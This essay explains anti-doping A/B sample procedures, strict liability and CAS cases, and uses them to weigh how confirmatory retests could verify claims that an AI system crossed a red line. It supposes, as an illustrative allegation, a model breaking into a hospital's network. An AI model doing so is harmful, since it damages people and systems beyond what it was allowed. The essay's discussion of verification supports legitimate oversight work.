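# Split-sample testing and the rights of the accused in anti-doping, and their use for evidence that an AI system crossed a red line

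## How doping is proved and what an AI breach case has to prove

Split-sample testing helps protect athletes accused of using banned substances. Officials divide one urine or blood specimen between two sealed containers, the A sample and the B sample. A laboratory tests the A sample first. If it finds a banned substance, the athlete can ask for a test of the B sample and watch it. If the B test does not confirm the first result, the charge that the substance was present will ordinarily fail.

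A comparable dispute could arise over artificial intelligence if a regulator or rival government tests an AI system and announces that it has crossed a red line, and the developer replies that the test was wrong. A red line is a behaviour, use or capability of AI that an agreement or law forbids outright. One possible way to settle the dispute is a confirmatory retest, analogous to the B sample, which would follow fixed rules and decide whether the first finding stands. Nobody appears to have published a proposal for such a procedure modelled on anti-doping. Whether it could work depends on what the sporting procedure proves and how many of the rules and institutions around it an AI agreement could reproduce.

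### The rulebook and the court

Anti-doping follows a private rulebook, the World Anti-Doping Code, which almost every government has promised to support. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) writes the Code and accredits the roughly 30 laboratories that test samples. It was founded in 1999, the year after the Festina doping scandal at the Tour de France. *The International Legal Framework for Fighting Doping in Sport*, a lecture for the United Nations (Pavot, 2025), describes WADA as a foundation under Swiss private law with its main office in Montreal, whose governance and funding are shared equally by governments and the sports movement.

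USADA, the American anti-doping agency, uses the term "signatories" for organisations that accept the Code in full. They include the International Olympic Committee, the international federations and the national anti-doping bodies. Signatories write the Code into their own rules, sometimes nearly word for word. In New Zealand, the Sport Integrity Commission's *Article 3* repeats the Code's provisions on proof but replaces "the Anti-Doping Organization" with "the Commission". States commit to the Code less directly, through a 2005 UNESCO convention, now with 192 parties, in which they undertake to support it at home.

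Final appeals in international cases go to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) in Lausanne, which the International Olympic Committee created in 1984. The Swiss Federal Tribunal can review CAS awards only on narrow grounds.

The 2021 Code applies until 31 December 2026. The 2027 Code, which WADA's Foundation Board approved in Busan in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sport Integrity Australia.

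### One case, from collection to appeal

Simona Halep, a Romanian tennis player and former world number one, lost her first-round match at the US Open on 29 August 2022 and gave a urine sample later that day. Her case fell under tennis's own 2022 anti-doping programme, which implemented the 2021 Code. The accredited laboratory in Montreal found roxadustat in her A sample. Doctors prescribe roxadustat for anaemia, but in sport it counts as a blood-doping agent because it increases red blood cell production and so the oxygen available to the body. Such a laboratory report is called an adverse analytical finding.

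According to the Independent Tribunal's *Decision on Liability and Sanctions*, the International Tennis Integrity Agency, which handles doping control for the sport, notified Halep on 7 October and suspended her at once. On 10 October she asked for the B sample to be analysed. The same laboratory analysed it a week later and found roxadustat again, and the agency charged her on 31 October.

Halep accepted the lab result and admitted the violation, but said the drug came from a contaminated supplement. Meanwhile, the agency brought a second charge based on her Athlete Biological Passport, a profile of repeated blood tests that experts compile and check for signs of doping. The tribunal heard both charges in London in June 2023, found both proved, and banned her for four years.

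On appeal, the Court of Arbitration for Sport (2024) upheld the roxadustat violation but accepted that the supplement was probably the source and that Halep bore no significant fault. It cut the ban to nine months. It also dismissed the passport charge, partly because it considered a private blood test that the first tribunal had disregarded. When CAS ruled on 5 March 2024, Halep had been out of competition for almost seventeen months, so the nine-month ban had expired long before the ruling.

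### Strict liability

Halep could win her appeal and still be guilty of a violation because anti-doping rules impose strict liability. Under Article 2.1 of the Code, the violation is the presence of the substance in the sample. Article 2.1.1 of the World Anti-Doping Agency's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* makes it each athlete's "personal duty to ensure that no Prohibited Substance enters their bodies", and the prosecuting body need not show intent, fault, negligence or knowing use. The World Anti-Doping Agency's *Redline 2021 World Anti-Doping Code and 2027 World Anti-Doping Code* shows the same wording in the 2021 edition. The prosecuting body also need not explain where the substance came from, as the Independent Panel (2025) stated when it heard a nandrolone charge against Aleksei Mokrov, a 19-year-old Russian tennis player. The agency had to prove only that his sample contained the substance.

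Intent comes in afterwards, when the panel sets the penalty. Under Article 10.2.1 of the 2027 Code the starting point for most serious substances is four years. An athlete who can show how the substance got in, and that the violation was not intentional, faces two. Under Article 10.5 an athlete who proves no fault or negligence at all serves no ban, though WADA's comment on that article reserves it for exceptional cases, such as sabotage by a competitor despite all due care. Even this blameless athlete loses the result of the competition where the positive test arose, because disqualification under Article 9 is automatic in individual sports. (Attempted use is an exception to all this. Nobody can attempt something by accident, so there the prosecutor does have to prove intent.)

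Pavot reports that critics call strict liability disproportionate. Strict liability also makes a correct laboratory result almost the whole case, because the presence of a banned substance is enough to establish the offence. An innocent athlete who does not know how the result arose can contest little except the analysis, which is why a second bottle is so valuable to the accused.

### Who has to prove what, and how firmly

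Under Article 3.1 of the World Anti-Doping Agency's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code*, the anti-doping organisation must prove a violation to the "comfortable satisfaction" of the hearing panel, which must take into account how serious the charge is. This standard has no set percentage, but it is higher than the balance of probability (more likely than not) and lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt. In its comment, WADA compares it with the standard most countries apply to professional misconduct.

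When the Code puts the burden of proof on the athlete, the standard is usually the balance of probability. Halep, for example, needed only to persuade CAS that contamination was more likely than not. The 2027 edition adds an exception for athletes who cannot show how the substance entered their body but seek a shorter ban based on scientific evidence that the result is incompatible with intentional use. They must meet the higher standard of comfortable satisfaction. Separate rules govern complaints about a laboratory's work, because accredited laboratories start with a presumption in their favour.

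Halep's passport charge shows how much judgement the standard of comfortable satisfaction leaves to the panel. Two expert panels applied it to the same 22 September blood sample, and only one was comfortably satisfied. They disagreed about what the readings meant in light of the other evidence, and testing a second bottle would have done little to settle that.

### Three things an accuser might allege about an AI system

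An AI red line can take several forms, and each requires different evidence. Suppose an AI agreement has a rule about breaking into computer networks. An accuser might allege any of the following.

- **Capability.** The model can break into a well-defended network without human help, and the agreement forbids anyone to build such a model.
- **Tendency.** The model does break into networks under some range of conditions, for instance when a break-in would be the quickest way to finish an ordinary task.
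- **Occurrence.** The model broke into a particular hospital's network on the night of 3 March.

If one verified success has proved that an AI system has a capability, a failed second attempt does not disprove it, because the second tester may have tried less hard or less well. In doping cases, by contrast, a B sample that does not confirm the A sample counts clearly in the athlete's favour.

A tendency is a rate, so the agreement would have to specify what rate is too high and under which conditions. A rule that the model must never do something resembles the Code's rule for most substances, under which any reported quantity is a violation (Article 2.1.3 of the 2027 edition). A limit of once in ten thousand runs resembles the decision limit that applies to some substances, which is a measured value above which the laboratory reports a finding.

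An occurrence is a past event, so server logs, the hospital's own records and witnesses would bear on it directly. Running the model again could show at most that it was capable of the attack or prone to it. The nearest equivalent in sport is the charge of use under Article 2.2, which an organisation may prove by any reliable means, including admissions, documents and witness statements. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for checking many kinds of claim about AI. These methods seem most needed for checking claims of an occurrence.

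Of the three, capability looks most like the presence of a banned substance, because it is a property of what was sealed and can be checked directly by a further test. An agreement could make a developer strictly liable for a forbidden capability, regardless of intent. Strict liability for an occurrence would be harder to defend because a model, unlike an athlete with one body, may run as thousands of copies at once, some of them held by customers or by thieves who have altered them.

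### Why two honest tests of a model can disagree

A model's behavior depends first on its weights, the numbers (often many billions) that it acquired in training. The weights need software to run them, and a developer usually adds standing instructions, filters that block some requests and answers, and tools such as a web browser. An evaluation is a set of tasks that testers give the model under stated conditions, with a rule for scoring the results.

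An accuser and a developer can therefore contradict each other even if both report honestly. They may have tested different versions, since developers update their models often. One may have tested the bare weights and the other the finished product with its filters on. They may have given the model different tools or amounts of time, prompted it with different levels of skill, or scored the same answer differently. Each side also has a motive to stop testing once it gets the result it wants.

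Chance adds to this, because most models generate text partly at random. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If it misbehaves once in a hundred runs, a tester who makes a hundred runs has about a 37 per cent chance of seeing no misbehaviour. If the rate is one in a thousand, that chance rises to about 90 per cent. In Mokrov's case, by contrast, the Montreal laboratory measured about 1.8 nanograms per millilitre of the nandrolone by-product in both bottles.

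Scher and Thiergart name three main difficulties when one country evaluates another's model: confirming that it is the right model, keeping the process secure for both sides, and making the evaluation effective. In November 2024, they doubted that solving the first two would be enough, because the science of evaluation was still at an early stage. The B sample mostly addresses a problem like the first. It helps to establish that the laboratory tested the right specimen properly, and it relies on a chemical method that people already have reason to trust.

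### The analogy in five premises

The argument for borrowing the anti-doping procedure is that a finding against an AI developer or a state should carry as much weight as a confirmed doping result if five conditions were met.

1. **A preserved specimen.** Someone sealed a copy of the accused system at the time of the first test, complete enough to run again, and nobody has changed it since.
2. **A qualified tester.** Whoever runs the retest has shown the competence to do it and has no stake in the result.
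3. **A second test.** The retest follows rules fixed in advance, addresses the same allegation as the first test, and could come out in favour of the accused. In sport that outcome has consequences: under Article 7.4.5 of the 2027 Code, an athlete suspended on the A sample alone goes free of that suspension if the B sample does not confirm it.
4. **An accused who can watch.** The developer or state can see enough of the retest to detect a mistake or a substitution.
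5. **A tribunal that hears challenges.** An independent body with authority over both sides can listen to objections and set the finding aside. Article 8.1 of the 2027 Code guarantees athletes a hearing before a fair, impartial and operationally independent panel.

The premises depend on one another. A perfect copy is of little use to a tester who cannot elicit the disputed behaviour, and watching a retest achieves nothing if no one will hear the complaint afterwards. The third premise also limits the cases covered, because when the allegation is that something happened, no retest of the model addresses quite the same allegation as the original evidence.

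### Consent

These rules bind athletes because they have agreed to them, at least formally. The introduction to the World Anti-Doping Agency's 2027 Code describes anti-doping rules as rules of sport that athletes accept "as a condition of participation". Halep accepted from the start that the tennis programme bound her and that the tribunal had jurisdiction. Pavot is sceptical about how voluntary this is. Athletes who want to compete internationally cannot choose another court, while parties to ordinary arbitration agree more freely. But the arrangement holds because the federations control access to international competition. An athlete who refuses to give a sample commits a separate violation, for which the 2027 Code sets a standard ban of four years.

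No one controls entry to AI development in that way. A government could legally require companies within its reach to accept preserved copies and retests. Companies elsewhere, and states themselves, would have to agree to the system and its tribunal before any accusation arose. Sport offers little guidance on the hardest case, in which the accused is a state. The UNESCO convention has no binding sanctions and no court, and Pavot finds no clear route for bringing a state-run doping programme before an international tribunal. After the scandal over the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, the penalties came from WADA and CAS, through the sporting system, and no binding international procedure held the state itself responsible. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will among governments, and they conclude that verification would still need some participation from the countries under scrutiny.

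## How the A and B samples work and what a matching result shows

The A and B samples come from one specimen, usually stay in one laboratory and go through much the same analysis. A matching B result therefore rules out some mistakes but not others, depending on how officials collect, divide and test the specimen.

Three WADA standards that take effect with the 2027 Code set out the steps. The *International Standard for Testing* (2025) covers collection, the *International Standard for Laboratories* (2025) covers analysis, and the *2027 International Standard for Results Management* covers what officials do once a laboratory reports a finding.

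### Filling the bottles

A doping control officer offers the athlete a choice of collection vessels. The athlete picks one, checks that its seals are intact and can ask for another. An official of the same gender then watches the urine leave the athlete's body, so that nobody can substitute someone else's. The athlete keeps control of the vessel until the urine is sealed.

Next the athlete chooses a kit containing the two bottles. The athlete and the officer check that the code numbers match, and the officer copies the code onto the doping control form. Under Annex C of the 2027 testing standard, the athlete pours at least 30 millilitres into the B bottle and then at least 60 into the A bottle. The athlete pours any surplus into the A bottle until it is full and then into the B bottle, leaving a little for the officer to check that the urine is not too dilute. The athlete seals both bottles,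 and the officer checks the seals in view of the athlete. Before they sign the paperwork, the athlete can record any complaint about how the session went.

WADA requires the sample bottles to be transparent, to survive storage at −80°C and at least three cycles of freezing and thawing, and to have seals that keep working for at least ten years. An accredited institution independent of the manufacturer must test the bottles.

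The papers sent to the laboratory show the code but not the athlete's name, and laboratory staff are not allowed to try to identify the athlete. They do learn the athlete's sport and any medicines the athlete declared.

The athlete divides the urine between the two bottles only after it has reached the vessel, so anything already in it ends up in both. The B sample therefore could not help Halep, because the roxadustat was in her urine, whatever its source.

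Blood collection follows the same pattern, with A and B tubes. Laboratories freeze urine, but under the 2027 laboratory standard they must refrigerate whole blood and never freeze it if they intend to test the blood cells.

### Testing the A sample twice

The laboratory freezes the B urine, opens the A bottle, and screens a small portion for signs of banned substances. Screening can be fairly rough. It does not normally have to allow for measurement uncertainty, and a mistake at this stage does not invalidate a finding that later work properly establishes.

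If the screening result is suspicious, staff take a fresh portion from the A bottle, put it in new test tubes and check again that the laboratory's internal code matches the code on the bottle. They then run a confirmation procedure, which WADA requires to distinguish the target substance from similar compounds at least as well as the screen does. Where possible, laboratories should also extract the substance differently or use another analytical method. Both stages usually combine chromatography, which separates the compounds in a mixture, with mass spectrometry, which identifies them by the masses of their molecules and fragments. Staff test known positive and known negative samples alongside the athlete's. Two qualified scientists independently review any positive result before the laboratory reports it.

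An adverse analytical finding on the A sample is already based on two analyses, a screening test on one portion and a confirmation test on a fresh portion. If another athlete's urine gets into the screening portion, the fresh portion will probably test clean and the lab will not report an adverse finding. The B test is mainly useful for catching accidents that affect both analyses, such as contamination of the A bottle itself.

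A laboratory may repeat the A confirmation if a control sample fails or the result is inconclusive, and the repeat cancels the earlier result. In principle, a laboratory could abuse this rule by repeating the test until it got a positive. To guard against this, staff must record every repeat and include the reasons in the documentation that the athlete can request.

### From the A finding to the B test

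The organisation responsible for the case (for Halep, the International Tennis Integrity Agency) first looks for reasons not to proceed. The athlete may have medical permission to use the drug, or may have taken it by a permitted route, such as an inhaler. An apparent departure from the collection or laboratory rules may also have caused the finding. If the organisation finds none of these, it notifies the athlete, who can ask for the B analysis by a reasonable deadline. Failure to ask may count as an irrevocable waiver.

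The athlete can also request the laboratory's documents on the A sample, but cannot delay the B test until they arrive. An athlete may therefore have to decide whether to contest the result before seeing how the laboratory reached it. WADA allows organisations to make athletes pay for a B test they request. The same notification offers a 25 per cent reduction in the ban to an athlete who accepts the violation and all its consequences within a short deadline. If the B test confirms the A result, the athlete has another chance to accept and may still get the reduction.

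The 2027 timetable is as follows.

| Step | Time allowed or recommended |
|---|---|
| Laboratory reports the A result | 20 days from receiving the sample, with longer periods for some tests |
| Organisation notifies the athlete | 21 days from receiving the finding |
| Organisation tells the laboratory whether to test the B | 30 days from the A report, if possible |
| Laboratory tests the B | As soon as possible, for example within 30 days of the A report |
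| Organisation and athlete agree arrangements for the B test | 20 days from the athlete's request, after which the test goes ahead with an independent witness |
| Laboratory explains a B result that does not match | 7 days |

Most of these time limits are targets, and missing one does not invalidate the finding. If the organisation notifies the athlete late, for instance, WADA treats the delay as a compliance matter. Meeting one target can also make another harder to meet, since an organisation that takes the full 21 days to notify the athlete leaves only nine days for a B test within 30 days of the A report.

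Earlier editions of the laboratory standard were looser about the timing of the B test. Sports Integrity Initiative's *The trouble with Ostarine* explains that the 2019 edition set a three-month deadline, which the 2021 edition replaced with "as soon as possible". Speed matters because some evidence, including the signs of a blood transfusion, decays in storage. If the athlete cannot attend on the scheduled date, the organisation must propose at least two other dates. Around a major event, though, it can schedule the test at very short notice and refuse to postpone it.

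The laboratory that tested the A sample normally tests the B sample too. Using a different laboratory requires exceptional circumstances and WADA's prior written approval. Staying with the same laboratory keeps the method the same and avoids moving the sample again. But the two tests may then share instruments, chemicals and staff, so a fault in the laboratory's equipment could affect both results.

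### What counts as a match

Before the laboratory opens the B bottle, the athlete, a representative or an independent witness checks the seal and the code. The substance determines what the laboratory must then find.

For most banned substances, the B test only has to show that the substance is present. Staff do not have to measure the amount, so the results match even if the A sample contained twice as much as the B sample.

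The same rule applies to drugs that the body does not make but that athletes may use up to a limit, such as the asthma drug salbutamol. For these, the A result must exceed the decision limit, while the B test need only identify the drug. An athlete whose A sample was slightly over the limit may therefore get no second measurement of the amount, which could be the only thing in dispute.

The requirements are stricter for substances that the body makes naturally, such as growth hormone, because their presence alone does not prove doping. For these substances, WADA requires laboratories to measure three portions of the B sample, if there is enough of it, and take the mean. The mean must exceed the decision limit, but it does not have to be close to the A value.

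In an invented example with a limit of 100 units, the A sample averages 110 and the three B portions read 103, 99 and 104. The B mean is 102, so the finding stands even though one portion was under the limit. If the portions had read 101, 98 and 98, the mean would be 99 and the B sample would not confirm the finding. Averaging three independent readings reduces random scatter by a factor of about 1.7 (the square root of three), but it does not correct for an instrument that always reads 5 per cent too high.

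Alternatively, the laboratory can confirm the finding with any validated method that shows the substance came from outside the body. One such method measures the ratio of carbon isotopes, which usually differs between synthetic testosterone and the testosterone the body makes. Because this method tests the hormone's source rather than its concentration, it can catch a mistake that a second concentration measurement would repeat.

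### Three routes to proof

Article 2.1.2 of the 2027 Code gives three ways to prove that a banned substance was present.

- The A sample is positive, the athlete waives the B analysis, and nobody tests the B.
- The laboratory tests the B sample, and it confirms what the laboratory found in the A.
- The laboratory splits the contents of one bottle into two parts, and the second part confirms the first. The athlete can also waive the second test.

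In its comment on the article, the World Anti-Doping Agency allows the prosecuting organisation to have the B sample tested even if the athlete has waived the test or not asked for it. One reason to do so would be to prevent a later argument about whether the athlete understood the waiver.

Laboratories split the urine in one bottle into A and B samples mainly when the other bottle is missing, leaking or short of urine, or when the laboratory has opened it by mistake. The organisation that ordered the test has to authorise the split, and the remaining bottle must be properly sealed. The laboratory tries to notify the athlete, then opens the bottle in front of the athlete, a representative or an independent witness. Staff test one part as the A sample, then reseal and freeze the other as the B sample. Laboratories can also split stored samples when they re-examine them.

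The Code treats a split bottle as sufficient proof, but splitting one bottle protects the athlete less than filling two at collection. The whole sample stays in one container until the laboratory divides it, so if something contaminated that container on the way there, both parts would test positive. A separate bottle might have revealed the problem.

### When the B does not match

A laboratory may repeat the B test if a control fails or the result is inconclusive. If the final B result is negative, the whole analysis counts as a negative finding. The laboratory must immediately inform WADA and the organisation handling the case, and it must investigate the discrepancy. Under the 2027 results management standard, the organisation then drops the charge of presence.

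In a comment on the rule, WADA warns that the A result is not necessarily wrong when the B sample fails to confirm it, because the substance may have broken down while the B sample was in storage. The rule gives the athlete the benefit of the doubt whichever result was correct.

The athlete may also face the separate charge of use under Article 2.2. The World Anti-Doping Agency says in its comment on the 2027 article that reliable data from one sample alone may be enough, if the organisation satisfactorily explains why the other sample did not confirm it. The organisation can therefore use the A result as evidence of use after the presence charge fails, and can maintain or reimpose a provisional suspension on that basis.

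There is a case for this rule, since a doped athlete should not escape a sanction because a freezer failed. But it is fair only if panels require evidence that the B sample degraded, such as a temperature record or a study showing that the substance decays. If an organisation could simply assert that the sample had degraded, a negative B result would protect hardly any athletes.

### Tyler Hamilton's frozen blood

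The American cyclist Tyler Hamilton won the time trial at the Athens Olympics in August 2004, and officials took a blood sample. The laboratory in Athens was using a new test for transfusions of another person's blood.

The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *Tyler Hamilton v. United States Anti-Doping Agency & Union Cycliste Internationale* (2006) explains how the test for transfusion of another person's blood works. Red blood cells have inherited surface markers, and all the cells a person makes have the same set. Doctors match donor and recipient for the main blood groups but generally not for the many minor markers, so blood is likely to contain two populations of cells with different minor markers after a transfusion. Laboratory staff attach fluorescent antibodies to a marker, pass the cells through a counting instrument and look for two separate peaks, one for each population. The method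 requires intact red cells.

Cyclingnews' *How Tyler's medal was saved* (2004) describes what went wrong, based on a report by WADA's observers at the Games. On 22 August the laboratory's director signed a report that classed the A sample as negative but "suspicious for a blood transfusion". The medical director of the International Olympic Committee (IOC) took no further action, and the laboratory froze the B sample. WADA's science director then intervened. A panel of outside experts reviewed the data and reclassified the A sample as positive on 16 September. Hamilton asked for the B analysis, but freezing had destroyed the red cells. On 21 September the IOC decided not to pursue the case, and Hamilton kept his medal.

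The IOC's announcement about Hamilton's B sample was misleading. According to Swissinfo, the IOC said that analysis of the sample had failed to confirm the original finding because there were too few intact red cells. The Court of Arbitration for Sport later recorded that nobody had tested the B sample. A missing result is weaker evidence of innocence than a negative one, but under the rules then in force it protected Hamilton from a sanction just as well.

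He had given another blood sample at the Tour of Spain on 11 September. This time the Lausanne laboratory found mixed populations for three markers in the A sample and the same three in the B sample. An Italian haematologist observed the B test on Hamilton's behalf. An American arbitration panel banned him for two years. On appeal he argued, among other things, that nobody had properly studied the new test's rate of false positives. CAS accepted the test as valid, but his objection was relevant because two matching results from an unreliable test would not have proved a transfusion. According to Cycling Weekly's *Hamilton formally stripped of 2004 Olympic gold medal*, the IOC eventually took back the Athens gold after he admitted doping during his career.

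Splitting the sample would not have saved the Athens case under the 2027 rules, because splitting requires a sealed bottle and the laboratory had already opened the A bottle. The organisation might have been able to bring a charge of use instead. It could easily have explained why there was no B result, but it would have struggled to show that an A result first reported as negative was reliable.

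### How often the two results disagree

In 2011 David Howman, then WADA's director general, suggested that sport might abandon the B sample. According to Cyclingnews' *WADA head proposes eliminating B sample in doping probes*, he said that the B sample contradicts the A "almost zero" per cent of the time, and that the rare exceptions might come from samples that had broken down or that athletes had manipulated. The anti-doping scientist Don Catlin objected that the change would take away athletes' right of appeal and harm laboratories too. TimesLIVE's *WADA suggests scrapping 'B' sample tests* (2011) reported that Howman wanted the idea debated in the next review of the Code. The 2027 Code retains the B sample.

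The phrase "almost zero" comes from an official's remark, and a published count of disagreements between A and B samples is hard to find. Relatively few cases could produce one. WADA's *2021 Anti-Doping Testing Figures* list 1,560 adverse analytical findings from 241,430 samples, or 0.65 per cent. Many B samples probably stay sealed, because athletes who know they took the drug have little reason to ask for the test.

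Even with an exact count, a low rate of disagreement between A and B results could mean that A results are nearly always right, or that whatever makes an A result wrong usually makes the B result wrong in the same way.

### Errors that a second bottle can and cannot catch

An example with invented error rates shows why the difference matters. A laboratory tests 100,000 samples from athletes who have not doped. One in 10,000 A samples tests positive because of a random laboratory mix-up, and another one in 10,000 because the athlete has a harmless biological trait that produces the same test result as doping. The A tests therefore produce about 20 false findings, ten from mix-ups and ten from the trait.

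Now suppose the laboratory tests all 20 B samples. For the ten athletes caught by a mix-up, the B sample would match only if a mix-up happened again, independently, and the chance of that is one in 10,000. Nearly all ten are therefore cleared. For the ten with the trait, the trait affects both samples, so the B samples match. About half the false findings therefore stand, each now confirmed by the B sample.

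Let *r* be the rate of random errors and *s* the rate of errors that both samples share. When both are small, the chance that a clean sample gives a false finding is about *r* + *s* with one test and about *r*² + *s* when a second test must confirm the first. Testing a third or fourth bottle would reduce the random part further, but the rate could never fall below *s*.

The calculation assumes that random errors in the two tests are independent, which is too optimistic if the same laboratory does both. Suppose that, because of a contaminated instrument or a careless routine, a mix-up in the A sample has a one-in-ten chance of recurring in the B sample. Then about one of the ten athletes wrongly caught by a mix-up would still get a matching result.

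If another 630 samples from doped athletes correctly test positive, there are 650 findings in all, close to the overall rate WADA reported for 2021. About 3.1 per cent of these are false before the B tests, and about 1.6 per cent of those that remain are false afterwards, provided every doped athlete's B sample matches. Ten of the 650 B tests, or about 1.5 per cent, would disagree with the A. If Howman's "almost zero" is roughly right, real laboratories make fewer random mistakes than this example assumes. That figure doesn't show how many athletes have the trait, since their two samples always agree.

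The table sorts some possible mistakes in the same way.

| What went wrong | Samples affected | Would the B test expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff contaminate the A sample in the laboratory | A only | Usually |
| Someone tampers with the A bottle after collection | A only | Yes, if the B is still secure |
| The collection vessel was dirty | Both | No |
| The officer records the code against the wrong athlete | Both | No |
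| The method mistakes a natural compound for a drug | Both | No |
| The decision limit is too low | Both | Usually not |

Tampering moves into the shared category if someone can open both bottles, as happened at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi.

A later test can reveal a shared error only if it differs from the first in the respect that was wrong. An isotope test can reveal that a hormone concentration was misleading, and a different laboratory can reveal a fault in the first laboratory's equipment. The same applies to retesting an AI system. If the original scoring rule counted harmless answers as dangerous, running the same tasks with the same rule on a perfectly preserved copy of the system would probably produce a matching result that was wrong for the same reason.

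## The athlete's right to be present when the B sample is tested

An athlete may watch the B test but ordinarily has no right to watch the A test. Watching can expose a broken seal, a wrong bottle or careless handling, but not a harmless biological trait or a badly set decision limit, since nothing in the laboratory would look wrong. From the early 2000s until at least 2016, CAS panels protected the right so strictly that they threw out B results that confirmed the A results if the athlete had not had a fair chance to attend. The Code now requires panels to consider whether a breach of this right could have caused the finding.

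### Who may attend, and what they sign

WADA's 2027 laboratory standard gives the athlete and up to two representatives the right to attend while staff open the B bottle, take out portions for analysis and reseal it. The athlete and one representative may also ask to watch the chemical analysis that follows, but the laboratory's director has to approve. They must keep to the laboratory's working hours and safety rules and put their questions only to the director or a designated person. They take no part in interpreting the data, but the athlete can request them and the laboratory's conclusions afterwards.

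A translator may attend if the athlete needs one, and the organisation handling the case may also send someone. The laboratory director can limit the number of people in restricted areas for safety or security.

Before laboratory staff open the bottle, one of them signs a statement that the seal is intact, there are no signs of tampering and the code matches the collection papers. The athlete, a representative or an independent witness signs it too. The athlete can stop the test at this point only by disputing one of those facts. If the athlete refuses to sign because the seal looks broken, for example, the laboratory must halt and ask the organisation for instructions, and the test may have to wait for another day. If the athlete refuses for some other reason, such as short notice, the laboratory carries on, informs the organisation and puts the reason in its report.

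Once staff have taken the portions, they should let the athlete choose the new seal from several identical ones, if available. Both sides then sign again to confirm that they watched the opening and that the bottle is properly resealed. If anyone refuses to sign this second time, staff note it in the report and the test continues. If the laboratory later needs more urine to repeat the analysis, it must reopen the bottle in front of the athlete, a representative or an independent witness.

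The power to stop the test therefore covers only what a layperson can check by eye. An expert who sees a technician reuse a dirty pipette can complain to the director and refuse the second signature, but cannot make the laboratory stop.

The laboratory may remove anyone, including the athlete, who disturbs the work or ignores instructions, and it must report the removal to the organisation. Interference can amount to tampering, a separate doping violation under Article 2.5 of the Code.

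An independent witness takes the athlete's place if the athlete declines to attend, fails to attend on a fixed date, or remains unavailable after reasonable attempts to find a convenient time. A witness also steps in if the test cannot be postponed and neither the athlete nor a representative can attend. The laboratory appoints the witness in consultation with the organisation in charge of the case, and may appoint one even if the athlete is coming. The 2021 edition of the standard requires the witness to be independent of the athlete, the laboratory and that organisation.

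The witness only checks the seal and the code. An athlete's own expert might also ask to watch the chemistry and would know what to look for. An athlete who gets a witness instead of an expert is still protected against a swapped bottle, but less so against bad laboratory work.

### Kaisa Varis and the missing week

Kaisa Varis, a Finnish biathlete, had already served a two-year doping ban as a cross-country skier when she gave a urine sample in Oberhof, Germany, on 6 January 2008. The A sample tested positive for EPO, a hormone that increases red blood cell production. Varis wanted an expert to attend the B sample test on her behalf. The expert was available about a week after the proposed date, and the laboratory's director later testified that it would have been feasible to delay the test that long. The International Biathlon Union went ahead with the test without waiting for the expert.

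The laboratory opened the bottle on 29 January. According to FasterSkier's *Kaisa Varis' B-Sample Positive* (2008), Pierre Jannier, a member of the union's own medical committee, attended on behalf of both the union and the Finnish Biathlon Association. The B result matched the A. The union announced the result on 31 January and banned Varis for life in February.

She appealed to CAS, where two scientists disagreed about whether her expert's absence mattered. Douwe de Boer testified that observers catch errors that the laboratory's documents do not show. Martial Saugy, who directed the accredited laboratory in Lausanne, thought the right to attend was unnecessary.

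De Boer's point applies when, for example, a technician picks up the wrong tube but writes down the right code. The paperwork will look perfect, and only someone watching would know. A defender of Saugy's view could reply that control samples, repeat checks of the codes and independent review of the data already catch most such slips, and that an observer standing across the room may not notice which tube the technician picked up. A count of B tests that an observer had stopped or corrected would help settle the matter. Without one, de Boer has shown that watching can help, but not that it often does.

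In March 2009 the panel disregarded the B result and annulled the ban because the union had not made reasonable efforts to let Varis's representative attend. It held that a reasonable opportunity to observe the B test was "of sufficient importance that it needs to be enforced" even if all the other evidence pointed to guilt. Jannier's presence did not make up for this, because he sat on a committee of the body accusing her, and the Finnish association could not stand in for Varis.

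The ruling required only reasonable efforts from federations, so an athlete could not delay a test indefinitely by naming an expert who was never free. But the union's position was weak because a week's delay would have caused it very little trouble. EPO may degrade in storage, and the 2027 standard allows a laboratory to insist on a date if waiting would significantly increase that risk. However, the director's testimony would have made it hard to use the risk of degradation as an argument against Varis.

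### Tong Wen and the test she had declined

Varis had asked for the B-sample test and wanted someone there. The judoka Tong Wen also won her case, although she had withdrawn her request for the test before the laboratory opened her B sample.

Tong, a Chinese heavyweight judoka and 2008 Olympic champion, won the world title in Rotterdam on 30 August 2009 and gave a urine sample the same day. Her A sample contained clenbuterol, a drug that some farmers use illegally to make livestock leaner. According to the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2010/A/2161 Wen Tong v. International Judo Federation (IJF)* (2011), the federation sent the result to the Chinese Judo Association on 29 September but did not tell Tong, who found out at a meeting with the association on 18 October.

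By her account, officials at the meeting urged her not to ask for the B test. They said that the result could not be wrong and that a second positive might bring a longer ban. She insisted on the test, with a representative present. In November, again by her account, the association's interpreter dictated a statement withdrawing the request, and she signed it. The association had told the federation of the withdrawal a day earlier, without consulting her.

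The federation had the B sample tested anyway on 25 November, without telling Tong or anyone acting for her. The B sample also contained clenbuterol, and the federation banned her for two years. She said she learned of the ban from the internet.

At CAS the federation argued that an athlete who had given up the B test could not complain about missing it. The panel did not decide whether her withdrawal was valid, because the judo rules gave her the right to attend any test of the B sample, whoever had asked for it.

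The federation weakened its own case by testing the B sample. If the withdrawal was valid and the B sample had stayed sealed, the A result alone would have proved the violation. Once the laboratory tested the B sample, the rules required a valid B result that confirmed the A result. The panel threw out the B result, so the federation had no proof. The federation never explained why it had ordered the test.

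During the appeal the federation offered a retest. Tong refused, and the panel did not hold that against her, because the laboratory had broken the seal long before and a retest could not give her the chance to see it intact. The panel contrasted this with a violation of the right to be heard, which a new hearing before CAS can often repair.

CAS annulled the ban in February 2011 and let her keep the Rotterdam gold. It added that its decision "should not be interpreted as an exoneration of her", because it had made no finding about whether she took clenbuterol, deliberately or otherwise.

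The panel relied on Varis's case and on an earlier one, CAS 2002/A/385, in which neither the athlete nor her federation had received notice of the B test. The panel in the earlier case accepted that attendance would probably not have changed the result, but it discarded the result anyway because keeping it would treat the athlete as "the object of the doping test procedure not its subject".

### Vadim Devyatovskiy and the representative he did not choose

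In July 2012 the international athletics federation had samples from its 2005 world championships in Helsinki reanalysed using methods that did not exist in 2005. The Lausanne laboratory reported positive results for five Belarusian athletes, and four of them received bans of two years to life. The fifth was the hammer thrower Vadim Devyatovskiy, whose sample contained two anabolic steroids, metandienone and oxandrolone.

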